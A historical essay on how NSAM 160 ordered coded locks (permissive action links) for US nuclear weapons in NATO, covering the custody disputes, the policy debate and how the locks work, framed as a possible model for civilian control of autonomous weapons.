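# Permissive Action Links and NSAM 160: coded locks on nuclear weapons as a model for civilian control of autonomous weapons

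## Who held American nuclear weapons before coded locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded device in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. On 6 June 1962 President John F. Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), which ordered the procurement of such locks for all American nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands. Until then the United States had relied on guards, keys, removable parts and written instructions to keep those weapons from firing without a president's decision. If coded locks can help keep nuclear weapons under civilian control, they might do the same for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Whether the comparison holds depends on why Kennedy wanted the locks, and his reasons go back to who held the weapons.

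Custody of a nuclear weapon means physically possessing it and being responsible for guarding it. Custody does not include authority, which is the legal right to order the weapon's use. Ability is the physical means to use it. A pilot carrying a live bomb has the ability to use it even when no order has given him the authority, and a president whose telephone lines are down keeps the authority but cannot exercise it. The disputes of the 1940s and 1950s were mostly about custody, which mattered because whoever had custody usually had the ability to use the weapon.

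### From the civilian commission to the armed services

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons under a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five full-time commissioners. The president could still transfer weapons to the armed forces. The AEC took over the stockpile in the last weeks of 1946, according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once-secret account by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). In April 1947 President Harry Truman was shocked to learn that the country had only about 13 weapons and that none was assembled.

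The services wanted the bombs back at once. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the military's atomic weapons organization, argued that the people who would use a weapon in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing it, and that a single chain of command should run from the commander-in-chief to the fighting unit. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought military technicians could not maintain such complicated devices, let alone improve them. In July 1948, with Berlin under Soviet blockade, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman for the stockpile. Truman refused and announced that custody of atomic weapons was "the proper function of the civil authorities."

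Civilian custody was already weakening in practice. By 1950, at a permanent storage site called Site Baker, eleven AEC employees worked alongside roughly 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons. At least one commissioner came to consider AEC custody "an empty concept."

Early atomic bombs came in two parts, a nonnuclear assembly and a removable capsule of fissile material, without which there could be no nuclear explosion. In the summer of 1950, Truman let the military store nonnuclear assemblies in Britain while the AEC kept the capsules at home. In April 1951 he transferred a small number of nuclear components to the military, and the Air Force moved these weapons to Guam that June. In June 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower allowed capsules to join the nonnuclear parts on ships and at some overseas bases, and in December 1954 he approved storage at operational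 bases inside the United States. Under the plan behind that decision, the share of nuclear components on bases and ships would rise from about 19 percent in December 1954 to about 40 percent by the following July. Sam Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961) forwarded an AEC paper to Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. The paper gave a somewhat higher estimate, that the Defense Department's requests up to October 1954 would have given it control of about half the national stockpile.

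Eisenhower at first kept the largest weapons out of military custody. From August 1955 the AEC retained custody of any dispersed bomb above 600 kilotons (about forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb), even when the bomb was on an Air Force base. The arrangement was awkward, and by 1957 the AEC's custodians at these bases were military officers designated as its representatives. On 26 February 1959 Eisenhower transferred the large weapons to military custody as well. The stockpile grew to roughly 12,300 weapons that year. According to AEC figures in the paper that Belk forwarded, the directives for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left the AEC with custody of less than 10 percent of the stockpile.

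The AEC thought military custody of the weapons was eroding civilian control. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense, told the president in April 1961 that he disagreed. He had a reasonable case, since the secretary of defense is by law a civilian and answers to the president. But he and the AEC were talking about different kinds of control. The president still had authority over the weapons, while almost everywhere the people able to use them were now in uniform, with no separate civilian custodian.

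Eisenhower had also pre-delegated some authority to use nuclear weapons, meaning that he gave commanders permission in advance to use them under stated conditions without a fresh order. In April 1956 he did this for the air defense of the United States, where crews might have only minutes to stop a bomber. Presidential papers declassified decades later show that he then extended the permission beyond air defense. Instructions completed in 1959 allowed certain senior commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack on the United States or its major forces if they had no time, or no working communications link, to reach the president. Kennedy inherited these instructions, and his advisers had some distrust of the leadership of Strategic Air Command, the bomber and missile force.

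### Allied aircraft, American warheads

In Europe, the same weapons were kept close to foreign troops. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, the NATO heads of government met in Paris and agreed to stockpile American warheads that allied forces could use in a war. The ally provided the aircraft or missiles, the crews, the storage site and the outer guard against saboteurs and enemy troops. The United States provided the warheads and a detachment of custodians who stayed with them. If war came and the president authorized nuclear use, the decision would go through General Lauris Norstad. As NATO's supreme commander in Europe, he would direct the allied units, and as the American commander in Europe, he would have the custodians release the weapons.

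NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control over access to a weapon that getting it without authorization would require "an act of force," but nobody specified how much force.

In practice that depended on how quickly a weapon had to be ready. The Pentagon office set out the procedures system by system:

- Warheads for slower systems, such as the Honest John battlefield rocket, stayed in storage in normal times. In an alert the American commander could allow crews to fit them, but a custodian kept back either the nuclear capsule or, in newer sealed designs, an arming plug without which the warhead could not detonate. He would insert it only after authenticating an order to fire.
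- Some Nike Hercules antiaircraft missiles had to stand on their launchers with warheads attached. The custodians there kept the arming plug and the motor igniters, and controlled the firing console.
- On the Thor and Jupiter, missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from Europe, taking out a vital part would have slowed the launch too much. The warhead stayed on, and launch required two keys, one in the hands of an allied officer and one in the hands of an American.
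- Allied strike aircraft went on Quick Reaction Alert. Norstad ordered this in January 1960 and the procedures took effect that July. Two aircraft in each approved squadron stood ready to leave within fifteen minutes with American bombs on board, and an American custodian had to keep the bombs under his control until release.

All of these controls depended on people or on objects that people held, and a plug or key works for whoever holds it. If an allied unit, or a faction of one during a coup, had overpowered a few American soldiers, no coded lock would have kept the attackers from using the weapon. The Pentagon's historians wrote that American custody of the two-key missiles "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

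### What Iklé calculated and what Congress saw

Fred Iklé, a sociologist at the RAND Corporation, which did research largely for the Air Force, had examined the danger in 1958 in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, written with Gerald Aronson and Albert Madansky. No American weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but Madansky, a statistician, explained that this record did not rule out a small chance of disaster per weapon, and that the total risk grows with the number of weapons and the number of times people handle them. To use invented figures, if each of 12,300 weapons had a one-in-a-million chance of exploding accidentally each year, the chance of at least one such explosion would be about 1.2 percent a year and nearly 12 percent over a decade.

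Iklé also worried that someone might set a weapon off on purpose. Devices that protect a bomb in a crash or a fire do little to stop someone who knows the arming procedure. His remedies included requiring two people to take part in arming a weapon and putting coded locks on the weapons.

Congress forced the matter. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, was responsible for overseeing all the government's work on atomic energy, and by 1960 it believed that the Pentagon was withholding information from it. James Ramey, who directed the committee's staff, complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the Defense Department had not officially told the committee about the two-key arrangement until the committee asked. He also wrote that the AEC and the Defense Department had developed "fictions" about who had custody of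 what, and he wondered whether the government was now applying the same fictions to its allies.

The Atomic Energy Act prohibited any foreign government from possessing an American atomic weapon. The president could transfer weapons to allies once hostilities began, according to staff research reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* (1962). The legal dispute was over custody before a war. When Congress loosened the Act in 1958, Defense Department witnesses assured it that nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft or missile. Two years later, warheads were on both. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, held that a bomb on an allied aircraft was already in joint custody and that Congress would have to change the law to allow it. Representative Chet Holifield had no doubt that the United States had lost possession "after the wheels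 are up." The Defense and State Departments maintained that the United States kept custody both before and after takeoff.

The State Department was defending arrangements it had not seen. The Defense Department had never volunteered the details, according to an internal memorandum held by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records. State tried to send its own people to inspect typical sites in the summer of 1960, but its representative got no further than Paris, where Norstad objected.

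In November and December 1960, Holifield led a subcommittee to 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The physicist Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, a consultant to the committee, took part in the inspection and told a story about it for decades afterwards. In the version quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos*, the visitors found a German or Turkish aircraft on the runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and fully operational nuclear weapons on board. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Eric Schlosser, in *Command and Control* (2013), adds that Agnew asked the sentry whether he would shoot the pilot or the bomb if someone tried to take off, and that nobody had ever told him which to do. The details are shaky (the quoted version leaves the country explicitly uncertain), but the scene fits the alert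 procedures that Norstad had put in force that July.

The committee sent its report to the new administration in early 1961. It concluded that the State and Defense Departments had failed to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act through their arrangements with allies and by withholding information from Congress. It called for permissive action links on all weapons in NATO Europe and for protection of warheads against rifle fire. A State Department appraisal from about February 1961, also published by the National Security Archive, lists six custody options that the committee wanted the government to consider. They ranged from complete American possession to outright transfer to individual allies, with the existing "fictional custody" somewhere in the middle.

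The State Department's critical appraisal said committee members had gone to Europe and "found what many of them hoped to find." This is probably partly true, since Anderson and Holifield had made up their minds about custody months before the trip. But doubts about their motives do not refute their findings. The loaded aircraft and two-key missiles were there, and the Defense Department did not deny it.

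### Always, never, and under whose control

The Pentagon had defensible reasons for keeping weapons this close to use. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when properly ordered and never to work otherwise, but measures that serve one aim tend to damage the other. Feaver adds a third demand, civilian control, which can conflict with both.

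The demands that nuclear weapons always be ready for use and never explode by accident conflicted in training exercises. The Atomic Energy Commission feared an accidental atomic explosion and wanted crews to practice with dummies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, answered that handling real weapons was essential to readiness. In November 1960, Eisenhower approved the Defense Department's proposal.

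Civilian control got in the way of always in June 1955, when a practice alert exposed serious delays in moving weapons from the AEC to the military. Eisenhower's remedy was to make the transfer automatic. From 1956 a senior commander could declare a defense emergency, and the AEC's custodians would hand over all finished weapons without waiting for specific approval from the president. (A revision in 1960 put the decision back with the Joint Chiefs or higher authority.)

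Civilian control can conflict with the "never" requirement by making accidents more likely. AEC custodians kept the capsules of large bombs until the president released them, and in the designs of the time, crews had to insert the capsule before loading the bomb onto the aircraft. A crew that loaded a bomb in a crisis before the capsule was released would have to take the bomb down, insert the capsule and load the bomb again, and each extra handling of a nuclear weapon under pressure is another chance for an accident.

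The committee faced the dilemma too. According to the State Department, it worried that nuclear weapons would spread to more countries and that allies might interfere when the United States wanted to fire.

### Kennedy stops the shipments

On 16 January 1961, four days before leaving office, Eisenhower signed one more dispersal plan. The AEC's acting chairman told Kennedy on 7 February that the commission would not carry out the plan until he had reviewed it. The commission was uneasy about sending more weapons to Western Europe and about losing what remained of its own custody. On 20 May, Kennedy adopted a compromise that Gilpatric had recommended. Weapons for American forces would go ahead, and only weapons for allied forces would wait for new studies of NATO strategy. That delay conflicted with Norstad's aim of enabling NATO's own forces to strike the Soviet targets that threatened them.

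Kennedy stopped partly for legal reasons. He wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law," in words quoted by the National Security Archive. His doubt was reasonable, given the ban on foreign possession, the assurances of 1958 and a committee report accusing two departments of ignoring both. He also doubted that orders alone would be enough. In April 1961 he had approved a policy review that recommended quickly securing the deployed weapons against unauthorized use and forbidding local commanders to fire them, even in self-defense, without the president's authority.

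The Joint Chiefs saw no need for change. In July 1961 John Pender, a State Department lawyer, read their paper on custody alongside one by Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official who proposed mechanical and electronic interlocks for the weapons. According to a National Security Archive summary reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, the Chiefs' paper left Pender with the feeling that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit," regardless of the president. Stern only partly persuaded him. Pender noted that an interlock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon but "would probably remove the primary motive for seizure." This was a strong argument for coded locks, because even if custody failed, a thief would be unable to use the weapon.

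As the crisis over Berlin worsened that summer, Kennedy asked for urgent measures to strengthen control over the weapons in Europe. Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied in a memorandum on 31 October (National Security Archive, *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*). A task force under General Earle Partridge had found the safeguards adequate for weapons in American hands, but it recommended further steps to prevent the seizure of weapons meant for allied forces, and it favored permissive links. Rusk added that the task force had not really concentrated on the security of the weapons, and that the Pentagon should look at the matter again.

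Kennedy kept the halt in place into 1962. On 1 May, at a White House briefing whose record is also at the National Security Archive, Gilpatric said that about 500 warheads had gone to Europe before Kennedy took office and that no substantial dispersal had followed. He was presumably counting only warheads for allied forces, since American units there had many more. He was there to explain why dispersal should now resume. Holifield asked whether the reasons were military or diplomatic, and Gilpatric answered that they were both. He said that Norstad wanted the weapons, although American forces outside the alliance's commands already covered about 90 percent of the Soviet targets, and that the allied units faced Soviet troops who had nuclear weapons. Plans for the locks were already under way, and later that month Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a memorandum on them.

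## What Kennedy ordered in NSAM 160, and why

NSAM 160 is just over a page long. Kennedy addressed it to the secretary of state, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the AEC and the director of the Bureau of the Budget, and attached Wiesner's memorandum of 29 May. Both texts are in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

Kennedy committed the government to procuring "appropriate devices" for all nuclear weapons dispersed or still to be dispersed to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. He noted that this was Alternative 5 in Wiesner's memorandum, the widest of five programs. The AEC would need a supplementary appropriation, and Kennedy told the officials concerned to work out how to present it. He told the secretary of defense to consult the State Department about the political problems of having some weapons assigned to American forces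 and others to allies, and then to submit an installation schedule for presidential approval "at the earliest feasible time." He also ordered the AEC to study, urgently, whether more advanced links with a wider range of capabilities were feasible and desirable.

In NSAM 160, Kennedy set no date for finishing the work, named nobody to hold the codes and gave no reason for wanting the locks. The evidence for his reasons is in the memorandum he was approving and the papers that led up to it.

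### Four aims for a lock

Kennedy had asked Wiesner a fairly narrow question: what locks were available, how fast the government could install them and what they would cost. Wiesner answered it, but he also pointed out that the right program depended on what the locks were supposed to prevent. He listed four possible aims, each of which he thought technically harder to meet than the one before:

- stopping a disturbed individual (an "individual psychotic," in his words) from setting off a weapon;
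- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or actual combat;
- making sure that an organized group or a foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized by force.

Wiesner did not choose among these but judged the value of the best equipment available. For aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles, the AEC recommended an electromechanical lock that had to receive a preset number. For weapons that could not easily take this lock, it proposed mechanical combination locks as a stopgap. It had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon that troops might carry close to the front. So even the widest program, which Kennedy's order described as covering all weapons, had a gap from the start.

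The disturbed individual was the easiest case. Wiesner thought existing precautions already dealt with this danger at least in part, and that the locks would add "probably decisive" protection. This seems right, because a lone soldier is unlikely to have the code, or the time and skill to get around the lock without it.

Wiesner was nearly as confident about military units, writing that the locks "would certainly deter" unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. But this depends on who has the code, and Wiesner also told Kennedy that any level of command could hold it, down to the American custodian standing next to the weapon. If the custodian knows the code, the lock can't stop the custodian from unlocking the weapon, though it still stops an allied pilot unless someone forces the custodian to reveal the code.

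The available equipment could not guard against seizure. Wiesner wrote that the weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and that this needed further development. That spring Maxwell Taylor, a general who advised Kennedy on military affairs, had visited the AEC's installations and described the simple lock made by Sandia Corporation, which engineered the nonnuclear parts of American weapons. In *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link*, Taylor (1962) reported that the lock would delay for two to four hours an intruder capable of taking a warhead apart, and that it gave no protection against tampering or sabotage. A few hours might be enough for American troops to reach a base that mutineers had taken over, but probably not if the allied government itself had taken the weapon and its army was guarding the road.

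Wiesner left the legal and political requirements out of his assessment as beyond the scope of his review, although legal doubts had helped to stop the shipments in 1961. A lock could not have settled the legal question anyway because, as Pender had pointed out in the State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), it would control the use of a weapon but not who had custody of it. Holifield raised a further difficulty at a closed session of the Joint Committee in September 1962 (the National Security Archive has the transcript). He said the Atomic Energy Act did not contain the word "custody." It used "transfer" and "possession," and a lock does not change who possesses a weapon or whether it has been transferred.

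### A crash program

Throughout, Wiesner described a "crash" program using "development quality hardware," meaning equipment that engineers had built and tested but not yet refined for mass production. The hurry dated from the previous year. In April 1961 Kennedy had issued NSAM 36, which the Federation of American Scientists lists as "Improving the Security of Nuclear Weapons in NATO." On 31 August, during the Berlin crisis, he sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara an urgent request, which General Partridge's task force was to take up.

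McNamara had by then ordered development of the link. In his October memorandum, now at the National Security Archive, Rusk described it to Kennedy as a combination lock whose number the custodians would receive only when someone authorized firing. The task force reported that American field commanders already had orders not to fire, or even make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. It thought the link would make those orders more effective, and it wanted the AEC and the Pentagon to speed up work on the device, which was still months away. Rusk enclosed a letter to McNamara for Kennedy to sign, expressing the hope that the new measures would take effect during the Berlin crisis, but the locks were still far from being in place when the crisis ended.

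In January 1962 Bundy asked Rusk and McNamara to assess what Norstad had told Kennedy about command and control of nuclear weapons (JFK Library, 1962). In April Kennedy decided to resume shipments to allied forces, probably in the order catalogued as *NSAM # 143*, "Nuclear Weapons for NATO Forces" (LBJ Library, 1962).

This decision made the locks more urgent because it would put many more American weapons within the allies' reach. At the briefing for congressional leaders on 1 May, Gilpatric said that about 1,000 more warheads would go to Europe for allied use. The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) lists 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for battlefield weapons and 480 for air defense. By 1 July the total for allied forces would be roughly 1,580, about three times what it had been when Kennedy stopped the shipments. One of Kennedy's conditions was that links go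 into the Jupiter missiles first, then into other weapons. But when Holifield asked, Gilpatric conceded that the warheads would ship before the links were in place. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, expected to start on the Jupiters late that summer and finish them by the end of the year or by the following fall.

The laboratories, meanwhile, had no instructions, and Taylor found two groups working toward different objectives that they had set themselves. Sandia's engineers were concentrating on a simple lock for the Jupiters that would also fit some other existing weapons. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, in California, was designing a much more ambitious system to guard against saboteurs, thieves, disturbed individuals and allies who seized a weapon. It would take several years to perfect, would need its own communications network to deliver the code in time, and would fit only new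 weapons. Taylor wrote that the groups needed to know which weapons to protect, how much time they had, how well the devices had to perform and where in the chain of command the code would be held. NSAM 160 settled which weapons to protect but left open where the code would be held.

### Five programs and their cost

At Wiesner's request, the AEC estimated the cost and completion date of five programs, from the narrowest that made sense to the widest. Each program includes everything in the one above it.

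| Alternative | Weapons covered | Total cost ($ million) | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert (four per squadron) | 2.9 | June 1963 |
| 2 | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | 8.1 | October 1963 |
| 3 | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, including those in Britain | 10.2 | December 1963 |
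| 4 | As above, plus American weapons committed and dispersed to NATO, except those on American delivery systems based in Britain | 15.2 | March 1964 |
| 5 | As above, plus American weapons based in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | 23.4 | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the last alternative. Congress would have to commit the full $23.4 million at once, although the AEC expected to spend only $10.7 million of it in fiscal year 1963. Wiesner rightly called the cost relatively small. The $10.2 million for Alternative 3, spread over the 1,580 warheads Gilpatric had mentioned, comes to roughly $6,500 a warhead, though the AEC may have counted the weapons differently. Wiesner concluded that Kennedy could choose purely on what he wanted the locks to achieve, rather than on cost or engineering.

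Putting locks on all the allied weapons would have cost $10.2 million. Kennedy's decision to include weapons held by American forces added $13.2 million, more than half the total, and delayed completion by eight months.

### Locks on American weapons too

The most important choice in the order was to lock the weapons held by American forces as well as those assigned to allies. Had Kennedy locked only the allied weapons, the device would have served to keep foreigners from using American bombs, which is more or less what the Joint Committee had wanted. Holifield recalled in September 1962 that Harold Agnew, on the tour of bases in 1960, had suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands, as a precaution against seizure or a "Colonel's Revolt." This was a sensible worry in an allied country with an unstable government, but it concerned foreign colonels. Kennedy's order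 made the device a check on American officers too, so that a squadron commander in England or a carrier pilot in the Mediterranean would also need a code from someone else.

A program limited to the allies would have left every nuclear weapon held by American forces in Europe unlocked, and there were many. In *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (1962), General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Bundy that the Air Force there had 45 nuclear-capable aircraft and 48 missiles on alert, and that the Army had dozens of nuclear-capable artillery and missile battalions. His staff thought these might be the only fully combat-ready forces in the whole allied command.

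Whether or not Kennedy gave the order because he distrusted his own officers, there is good evidence that his advisers worried about them. In February 1961 Wiesner and the Pentagon's Marvin Stern briefed Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who was reviewing NATO policy for Kennedy. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records the meeting. Stern said that a few enemy weapons could destroy the headquarters in Washington, Omaha and Norfolk and so prevent anyone from giving the order to attack. The military did not seem worried, because they reasoned that aircraft commanders, as loyal Americans, would know that a war had started and would go ahead with the attack.

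Stern thought this was dangerous. If a nuclear weapon went off by accident near Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha, an aircraft commander on alert at Lincoln Air Force Base, 40 miles away, could see the mushroom cloud and conclude that the Soviet Union had attacked. Stern thought such an accident could happen. Four weeks earlier a B-52 had lost a wing over North Carolina, and as one of its bombs fell, lanyards had pulled safety devices into the armed position.

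He developed the point in a paper for Gilpatric that March. According to the State Department analysis, Pender saw three dangers. A local commander who knew how bad his communications were might decide that waiting was too risky and fire without an order. A commander who did wait might lose his weapons to an enemy attack before the order arrived. And allied personnel might seize a weapon and fire it. Pender thought that a mechanical lock would help stop allied personnel but would do little to stop an American commander from firing without an order. He wanted an electronic lock for that purpose, one that someone could open remotely, and he noted that in principle the president could then control the final arming of the weapons. Stern had warned that such a lock was some years off.

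Wiesner raised the same concern in his memorandum, writing of unauthorized use by "our own or allied military forces." Treating everyone alike also had a diplomatic reason, since allied governments might have taken offense if the United States had locked only the weapons meant for them. Officials from the White House, Defense and State had told the Joint Committee that American nuclear arrangements in NATO should be uniform. They had already applied this principle when they decided to keep two-stage weapons (hydrogen bombs) off allied alert aircraft and took them off American alert aircraft too. Committee members wrote to Kennedy in May 1962 that they disagreed with the principle. Kennedy's instruction to consult the State Department about the politics of American and allied weapons suggests that he had the diplomatic issue in mind too.

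Both reasons probably counted, but the papers do not show how much each mattered. An officer with a locked weapon could not arm it without the code, whether the president doubted the officer's judgment or merely wanted to spare the Italian government's feelings.

### The military objections

In the spring of 1961, in the custody paper that alarmed Pender, the Joint Chiefs had argued that operational readiness ruled out absolute security. Any balance between the two had to take into account how far the allies trusted one another, how much faith one had in military command and discipline, and what American law and international politics required. The Chiefs believed that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness," and they described the weapons in Europe as adequately safe given their operational requirements.

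Pender thought the statement about single devices assumed its own conclusion, and he had a point. A lock that reassured a president might make him willing to keep weapons on alert that he would otherwise have withdrawn. Pender's more basic objection was to the Chiefs' assumption that it was primarily their job to decide how much weight to give law, diplomacy and trust as well as readiness. He proposed that the Chiefs say what readiness needed, that civilian departments judge what losses were acceptable in their own fields, and that the president settle any disagreement. NSAM 160 came about in roughly this way.

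By 1962 the objections had become more specific. One was that hurriedly made hardware might turn a good weapon into a dud. Wiesner answered that the equipment and its installation were simple, and that people now generally agreed it would not reduce the weapon's inherent reliability. There was less agreement than he implied. In September the Joint Committee still supported the links but worried about putting them on every weapon system before anyone had experience using them.

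The more serious objection was readiness, which Lemnitzer raised with the committee at the September session, shortly before he was due to replace Norstad as NATO's supreme commander. He accepted that the link had a use in certain areas. But he said communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous," and if an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American troops might be left with weapons that did not work. "We can be disarmed, in effect," he warned, by a device that the government had rushed into service. Holifield welcomed the warning. On his tour he had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. A year earlier, Partridge's task force had similarly feared that the enemy would destroy the weapons in Europe before anyone could authorize their use.

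Wiesner had two replies to this in the memorandum that the White House attached to the order. The first was that a unit needs an order to fire anyway. If headquarters can transmit a "go code," a coded order to attack, it can transmit the unlock number with it. If it can't transmit a go code, there is presumably no control over the weapons. This argument is strong as long as nobody is allowed to fire without a fresh order. It is weaker where a president has pre-delegated authority, as Eisenhower had done. A commander with that authority might not have the number, and without it he could not fire. Giving the number to such commanders would solve this problem, but the lock would then no longer restrain them.

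Wiesner's other reply was that the arrangement was reversible. If circumstances demanded it, the government could release the combination to the American custodian with each unit, and the weapons would be as ready as they had been before. Wiesner stressed this, but he acknowledged that the degree of control would also return to what it had been. A president is most likely to release the combinations early when war seems close and he doubts that his communications will survive. Officers are also most likely to fire on their own initiative when tension is high, and the locks were meant partly to prevent that. Their value in a crisis would therefore depend on how long the president was willing to withhold the combinations.

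The remaining objection was that a lock implied distrust. The Chiefs did not say this explicitly in 1961, but Pender detected in their paper a suspicion of anything that could bypass the established chain of command. Lemnitzer came closer to saying it in 1962, when he doubted that the government should move "at all" on weapons strictly in American custody, where no outsider could get at them. Holifield agreed, telling Lemnitzer that the decision had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated" and that locks on American ships could cause unnecessary delay. Both men assumed that the danger came from outside the American forces. Wiesner did not argue the point with them directly, but he had included American forces among those that might use a weapon without authority, and Kennedy accepted the resulting program.

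Holifield had done more than almost anyone in Congress to expose how weak American control of nuclear weapons in Europe was, yet he now sided with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs against the fullest version of the remedy. His position was consistent, because he had always objected to American weapons in foreign hands and had never asked for a device to restrain American commanders.

### After the order

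Government papers from September 1962 show that work on the locks was unfinished, although some accounts say it was completed that month. The Joint Chiefs had submitted an installation schedule on 11 August. Lemnitzer's copy of the Joint Staff's 8 September briefing for Bundy shows that McNamara was still considering the schedule and had not yet sent Kennedy his recommendations. The staff still referred to "possible" installation. On 18 September Holifield said the administration had requested the money, which he put at $23.3 million. Wiesner had not expected even the smallest program to be complete before June 1963, and his date for the one Kennedy chose was August 1964.

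Work was under way by then. After two of its technicians joined a survey of NATO's weapon systems, Sandia developed another permissive device in six weeks and demonstrated it. McNamara also ordered a study of communications in Europe, to trace the network from every nuclear site up to the American headquarters. The headquarters was to send unannounced practice release messages down the normal chain of command and report what needed correcting. The Joint Staff expected results by 1 October. These exercises were a practical test of Wiesner's claim that a number could be sent wherever a go code could.

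On 22 March 1963, NSAM 230, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), gave the program the highest national priority. The Federation of American Scientists' list of Kennedy's memoranda includes only a few with similar titles, one of them for the Apollo moon landing. Such a ruling normally gave a program first claim on scarce materials and contractors' time, which suggests that PAL was still unfinished.

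NSAM 160 did not apply to the Minuteman missiles based in the United States, and officials were slower to decide about those. In August 1963, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put the question off until officials had considered a feasibility report. On 13 November, nine days before he was killed, Kennedy (1963) used NSAM 272 to approve a procedure for drawing up safety rules for nuclear weapons and to ask McNamara and Seaborg for a summary of the general rules and of the procedures for the permissive links.

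## How the lock works inside the weapon

Entering the right code into one of the locks Kennedy ordered, called permissive action links (PALs), made it possible to arm a weapon but did not fire it. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, by Sandia engineers Plummer and Greenwood (1998), describes a nuclear weapon as detonators, chemical explosives and nuclear material controlled by arming, fuzing, firing and safety systems. Arming makes the weapon ready, fuzing sets the moment of detonation, and firing delivers energy to the detonators. A PAL acts on the arming system. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a history of weapon safety, security and use control by William Stevens (2001), an engineer with three decades in the field, explains that a PAL is normally an open switch in the arming circuits that closes when the right code is entered.

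The lock checks only whether the code is correct, not who entered it or whether the president ordered the unlocking. Anyone who has the code and can reach the weapon can therefore unlock it.

The government still keeps the designs secret. Public sources are fairly reliable on code lengths and what the locks do, but much less reliable on what is inside them.

### The equipment of 1962

Harold Agnew of Los Alamos proposed the basic design in January 1961, before Kennedy signed NSAM 160. A small coded receiver deep inside the weapon would be wired to a connector that the crew could reach. A switch in the receiver would interrupt the arming circuits until the right signal came through the cable, and the government would be able to change the signal. The crew would do everything from outside the weapon and would never need to touch the switch.

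Sandia's electromechanical lock followed the same idea. Once someone had entered the preset number, an electrically driven mechanism closed the switch.

On bombs that could not easily take this lock, the stopgap combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. According to Wiesner's memorandum, which the White House attached to the order, the plugs would be kept in safes built to destroy their contents. The plugs for the 8-inch artillery shell and for short-range missiles such as Honest John would be kept in the same kind of safe. A crew would therefore need both the combination and the plug, and someone would have to open the lock by hand at the weapon.

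Wiesner wanted better devices to replace the combination locks, and an electronic lock built into the electronics of every future weapon, "so that the option of a permissive link would always exist." A president could decide later whether to use the lock, without sending technicians around Europe to refit thousands of warheads. According to Stevens, the AEC gave Sandia the main responsibility for this work, and Sandia adapted the more ambitious concept the Livermore laboratory had been developing.

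Published accounts disagree about how many digits the first locks took. Wiesner's memorandum mentions only a "preset numerical code." Schlosser, in *Command and Control*, describes a prototype that Agnew took to a closed hearing of the Joint Committee. Two custodians each entered part of a four-digit code by turning knobs on a decoder. Other accounts say that the earliest combination locks had three digits and later ones four, while an official list from the 1970s gives five for the mechanical locks. In *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (2020) says that pilots entered six digits on a keypad in the 1950s. Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting different devices as the first lock. Four digits is the best-supported figure for the early electromechanical switches, but the number for the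 mechanical locks is uncertain.

### The lettered categories

Later locks carry category letters. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls them "coded switches" and says they supplement the administrative controls on nuclear weapons. The catalogue date is doubtful because the document refers to the Department of Energy, which was created in 1977. The table below follows Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), which lists no category E.

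| Category | Digits | Limit on wrong tries | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | Not given | None listed | Mechanical combination lock |
| A | 4 | None listed | Electromechanical switch |
| B | 4 | Later version only: lockout until someone resets it | Works from the ground or from the aircraft |
| C | 6 | Yes, then lockout | One code |
| D | 6 | Yes, then lockout | Several codes |
| F | 12 | Yes, then lockout | Several codes |

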